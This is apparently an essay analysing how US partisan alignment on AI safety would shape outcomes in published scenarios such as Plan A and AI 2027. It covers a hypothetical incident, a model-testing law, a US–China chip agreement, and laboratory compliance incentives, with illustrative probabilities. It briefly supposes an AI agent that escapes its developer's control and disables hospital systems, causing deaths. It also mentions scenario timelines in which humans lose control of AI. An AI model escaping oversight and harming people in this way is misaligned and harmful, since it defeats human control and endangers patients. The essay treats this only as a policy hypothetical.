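- **Plan S:** a worldwide shutdown

The scenario's main story is about Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave naturally. A "wise statesman president" proposes the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, agreed with an interviewer on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* that the scenario assumes the policies it proposes are adopted. He sees it as a way to test whether a plan still works once someone has thought through the details.

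That is a reasonable way to test a plan, but it doesn't address who would vote for the plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine", since Congress controls spending, courts rule on property rights, and states influence construction. Zvi Mowshowitz lists "America would never do it" first among common criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and replies that anyone who believes this should start looking for an alternative.

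In an online discussion of the plan, Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter measures if the "political will" appeared. But the same amount of political will can have very different effects depending on which party it comes from. For example, a treaty would have a much better chance in the Senate if support for a slowdown were spread evenly between the parties.

Other published scenarios also leave this out. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents five scenarios that vary in how fast AI improves and how centralized its development is. Forecasts for the 2028 election cover parties in more detail but safety in less. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts anti-AI candidates in both parties. Gardels' *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* describes Democrats, Republicans and technology companies converging on the idea of giving the public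 a stake in AI wealth. The parties could agree on that without agreeing to require safety testing of AI models.

### Four worlds

To see how parties affect these scenarios, we can ask whether a politician's party predicts their position on AI safety, and whether the governing coalition (the president and enough of Congress to pass laws) favours restraint or speed.

| | Governing coalition favours restraint | Governing coalition favours speed |
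|---|---|---|
| **Polarized world** | Partisan brake: one party governs and restrains AI over the other's opposition | Partisan race: one party governs and speeds AI up over the other's opposition |
| **Bipartisan world** | Shared brake: most of both parties accept binding safety rules | Shared race: most of both parties put beating China first |

When nobody has enough votes to pass legislation, people who favor faster AI development have an advantage. Companies can build whatever the law doesn't forbid, so those who want restraint have to pass new laws, while their opponents only have to block them.

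In December 2026, the United States is closest to a partisan race, although some prominent Republicans want binding rules. The new Democratic majorities won't change that by themselves.

### A serious incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and disables hospital computers in several states, and patients die.

In a partisan race, the administration has already told voters that such fears are exaggerated. Admitting that AI caused the deaths would prove the opposition right, so officials have a strong reason to blame hackers, the hospitals or one careless company. The opposition has just as much reason to keep AI in the news. Attacking the industry "worked every Democratic muscle", according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Voters would hear two accounts of the same event, as they did with COVID-19, and could soon disagree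 about what had happened.

A government that favours restraint would act faster, probably through emergency orders. But if only one party supported those orders, the other would get no credit for any success and would have a strong incentive to publicize the drawbacks, which would be easy to find if the orders took a popular chatbot offline.

If both parties supported slowing AI development, politicians in each could point to their own earlier warnings, and neither side would have to concede that the other had been right. A bill that members of both parties had already drafted could advance quickly.

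If both parties supported an AI race, they would instead conclude that American AI needs better protection from enemies. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, after China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on its Chinese rival. Meanwhile, development speeds up.

An incident could also move the country from polarization to bipartisanship, or the reverse. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. A disaster with an obvious cause might change a president's mind about AI as abruptly, and much of the president's party would probably follow. An ambiguous incident, such as a market crash in which AI trading was one of several causes, would let each party keep its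 own explanation.

### A testing law

Next, suppose Congress considers a bill that requires independent tests of the most advanced models and lets the government delay the release of a model that fails.

If both parties support limits on AI, a bill to impose them can survive a filibuster, and most of the argument is about details such as whether it overrides state laws. Because both parties have voted for the bill, neither has much to gain from promising to repeal it.

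In the partisan-brake world, a filibuster may stop the bill even if one party holds the presidency and both chambers. The president could instead order tests of any model the government buys, but a successor could revoke the order. The majority could also abolish the filibuster and pass the bill with 51 votes, but a later majority could then repeal the law with 51 votes too.

If the party that favours speed is in power, the bill fails in Congress or the president vetoes it. States run by the other party then write their own rules, the administration challenges them in court, and companies spend years unsure which rules apply.

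If both parties want America to win the AI race, they might well pass a testing law by a large margin. Both can support tests for bioweapons or for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit. They would be less willing to let an agency hold back a model because it might escape human control, since America could lose its lead during the delay. The resulting law might resemble the fictional AI Transparency Act, which passes but changes little. A large majority for "AI testing" would therefore be weak evidence of restraint unless the law let somebody stop a release.

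### An agreement with China

Under Plan A, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides could inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to develop, but the agreement would have to keep political support until about 2040.

Alexander cites two precedents of agreements that collapsed, and they had very different support in Washington. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. It lasted through presidents of both parties until Russia suspended participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Republicans strongly opposed it, and Trump withdrew in 2018. Two cases are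 too few to prove that support from both parties made the difference, but abandoning a deal is politically easier for a president whose own party never wanted it.

Support from both parties could make an agreement with China much more likely to last. An agreement that began in 2029 would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach 2040. Suppose only one party supported it, that party had a 50% chance of winning each election, and the other party would always withdraw. The agreement would then have a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of reaching 2040. If both parties supported it, and there was only a 10% chance after each election that the president would withdraw, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. China's leaders can do the same calculation, so they might demand larger concessions at the start or hide more of their chips if only one party supported the agreement.

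The elections would also take place during economic upheaval. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even with generous government payments, a challenger who blamed the agreement for people's troubles might find a large audience.

In a partisan race, the president has no interest in a deal with China, and the opposition's calls for one make it look like their project. But a president whose party favoured speed would be unusually well placed to change course, because the opposition would already support talks and the president's own party would be less likely to suspect weakness toward China. Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist, had this advantage when he visited Beijing in 1972.

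Politicians have fewer options when both parties support an AI race, because both could accuse anyone who proposes a slowdown of surrendering. They might still accept narrow agreements, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Domestic limits on AI also don't guarantee a restrained foreign policy. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee shuts down the dangerous model, but the United States tightens its export controls and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". A real coalition for testing could divide over foreign policy, since Republican voters are much less supportive than Democrats of international coordination on AI.

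### A laboratory decides whether to comply early

A laboratory that expects a testing law can hire staff and build the necessary systems in advance, or it can wait. If preparing early costs K and would save S once a law passed, and p is the chance of a law, preparing pays when:

p > K / S

Suppose preparing early for a law costs a company $100 million. If it waits and a law passes, it has to delay a major release, which costs it $400 million. Preparing early is worthwhile if the chance of a law is above 25%.

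If both parties support AI safety rules, the rules are likely to last. An AI company's rivals will have to comply too, so being careful puts it at little disadvantage. If only one party supports the rules, they may last only until the next election. A company might then hire temporary contractors to do the minimum needed to comply, and give the money it saves to candidates who promise repeal.

Under a partisan race, federal rules are unlikely, but the laboratory still has to comply with laws in states such as California and New York. It might also prepare for the other party's return to power. Under a bipartisan race, the government would be an important customer and would care most about secrecy, so it would reward the laboratory for complying with security requirements. In *AI 2027*, a Defense Department contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance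 within two months. The company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will leak.

A laboratory's attitude toward regulation also depends on its market position. OpenBrain's competitors ask for immediate regulation once they realize they can't catch up, but OpenBrain has the president's support.

These decisions also affect politics. A company that has already paid for testing has less reason to fight a law, and may even want one that burdens its unprepared rivals. If every company thinks a law is unlikely, none will prepare, and all will have a reason to lobby against it.

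### How likely is a testing law? An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how party sorting and a serious incident might combine, and they are not a forecast. Assume a 60% chance that members of Congress will be sorted by party on AI safety, and a 30% chance of a serious AI incident by the end of 2029. Assume also that neither makes the other more likely. The chances of a federal testing law by the same date are:

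| | No serious incident (70%) | Serious incident (30%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by party (60%) | 5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Not sorted (40%) | 15% | 60% | 28.5% |
| Combined | 9% | 36% | 17.1% |

Each combined figure is a weighted average. The figure for the sorted case is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 9.5% + 0.4 × 28.5% = 17.1%.

An incident has the largest effect on the chance of a law, raising it from 9% to 36%. If the parties don't split over AI safety, the chance rises from 9.5% to 28.5%, which would be enough for the laboratory with a 25% threshold to start preparing.

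An incident raises the chance of a law by 45 percentage points if the parties haven't taken opposing sides on AI safety, but by only 15 if they have. Much of the benefit of keeping AI safety out of party politics would therefore come after an incident.

The ranking depends on one uncertain number, the 20% chance of a law after an incident in a sorted country. If that figure were below about 11%, sorting would matter more than an incident. If it were 5%, meaning the governing party had completely explained the incident away, sorting would change the overall chance of a law by 23.5 points and an incident would change it by 18. The 2022 gun law suggests that a shock can still win some votes across party lines, while COVID-19 suggests that the parties may respond by moving further apart.

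An incident could also cause sorting. If it raised the chance of sorting from 60% to 80%, the chance of a law after an incident would fall from 36% to 28%, which is still three times the chance without an incident.

### What if it all happens in one presidential term?

Parties may matter much less if AI improves very quickly. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and after December people have probably lost any chance of keeping control. That leaves no time for an election and hardly enough for Congress to pass a complicated law. A ten-person committee casts the decisive vote, and which ending follows depends on whether two members change sides.

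Seth Herd makes a similar argument about the next president in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. He thinks that much of the period when decisive progress is likely falls in the 2029 to 2033 term, and that a president can slow development without waiting for Congress. He advises electing someone "from either party" who takes the danger seriously.

Any forecast that depends on party alignment has a serious problem if the decisive year is 2027 or 2028, because Trump and the heads of a few laboratories will probably matter more than anything in the four-worlds table. Even a large bipartisan majority in Congress might not learn what a new model could do until its developer had been using it for months.

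Parties still affect who becomes president, though. Herd expects every general-election candidate to talk about caution, so he thinks the real choice will come in the primaries. That is probably right in a bipartisan world, where each party has some candidates who favor restraint and others who favor speed. In a polarized world, all the serious candidates in a party would hold similar views, so voters would choose between restraint and speed in the general election.

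The current contenders don't fit neatly into either pattern. One commenter on Herd's post described Vice President J.D. Vance as having read *AI 2027* but still wanting to go faster. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wants to halt data center construction but dismisses AI as a bubble. Another commenter doubted that AI would decide many primary votes, because voters care more about the economy.

The parties' choices now could also limit or help a future president. A president who wanted to slow AI development quickly would be much better off with a working testing agency, trained inspectors and legal authority that courts had already accepted. Congress would have to create most of this before a crisis, and support from both parties would matter a great deal at that stage.

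Timelines are also uncertain. Kokotajlo has pushed back his estimate since *AI 2027* came out, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. His group's newer date for superintelligence without government action is 2030, which falls in the next president's term. The objection is therefore strongest for the next two years and weakens with each election held before AI progress becomes decisive.

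### Signs that would tell the worlds apart

The thresholds below are judgments, set far enough from the latest readings that ordinary sampling error is unlikely to cross them.

| Sign | Latest reading | Points to a polarized world | Points to a bipartisan world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party gap on whether government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 22 points, summer 2026 | 35 points or more, twice in a row | 10 points or less, twice in a row |
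| Party gap on mandatory tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 0 points, June 2026 | 20 points or more, twice in a row | Under 10 points, twice in a row |
| Sponsors of the main testing bills | Leaders from both parties on four of five AI safety proposals, fall 2026 | Fewer than five Republicans in Congress on any such bill | At least a tenth of each party, in both chambers, on one bill |
| Party gap in a Senate vote on a separate testing bill | No vote yet | 80 points or more | 40 points or less |
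| Party platforms in 2028 | Not yet written | One party promises mandatory testing and the other rejects it | Both promise it, or both reject it |

The margin of error on one party gap in the Annenberg question is about 8 points, so the margin on a change between two surveys is about √2 × 8, or 11 points. A rise in the gap from 22 to 35 points would exceed that. But answers to the Annenberg question may depend on who is president, so the question about mandatory tests is a better guide. A gap on both questions would be much stronger evidence than a gap on only one.

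A tenth of the Republicans in the next Congress would be 18 representatives and 5 senators, which is a higher bar than having one Republican appear with a Democrat at a press conference. If all 56 Democrats in the Senate voted yes, a gap of 80 points or more between the parties would mean that at most 8 of the 44 Republicans joined them. A gap of 40 points or less would require at least 27. The bill should be limited mostly to testing.

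Party platforms are easy to compare but often vague. A promise to "win the AI race safely" shouldn't count as a commitment, since any candidate in *AI 2027* could make it. The 2024 Republican platform was more specific, promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. A useful commitment in 2028 would specify a legal duty, such as independent testing before release.

None of these signs alone can distinguish a shared brake from a shared race, because the parties could vote together for either. The best test is whether the government can delay a model's release over the developer's objections, and whether it has done so at least once because of the risk of losing control of a model. If both parties support a law that doesn't grant that power, or an agency has the power but clears every model that fails its tests, the country is probably in a shared race. Bill sponsorship should give the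 first indication in early 2027, when members of Congress reintroduce their AI bills.
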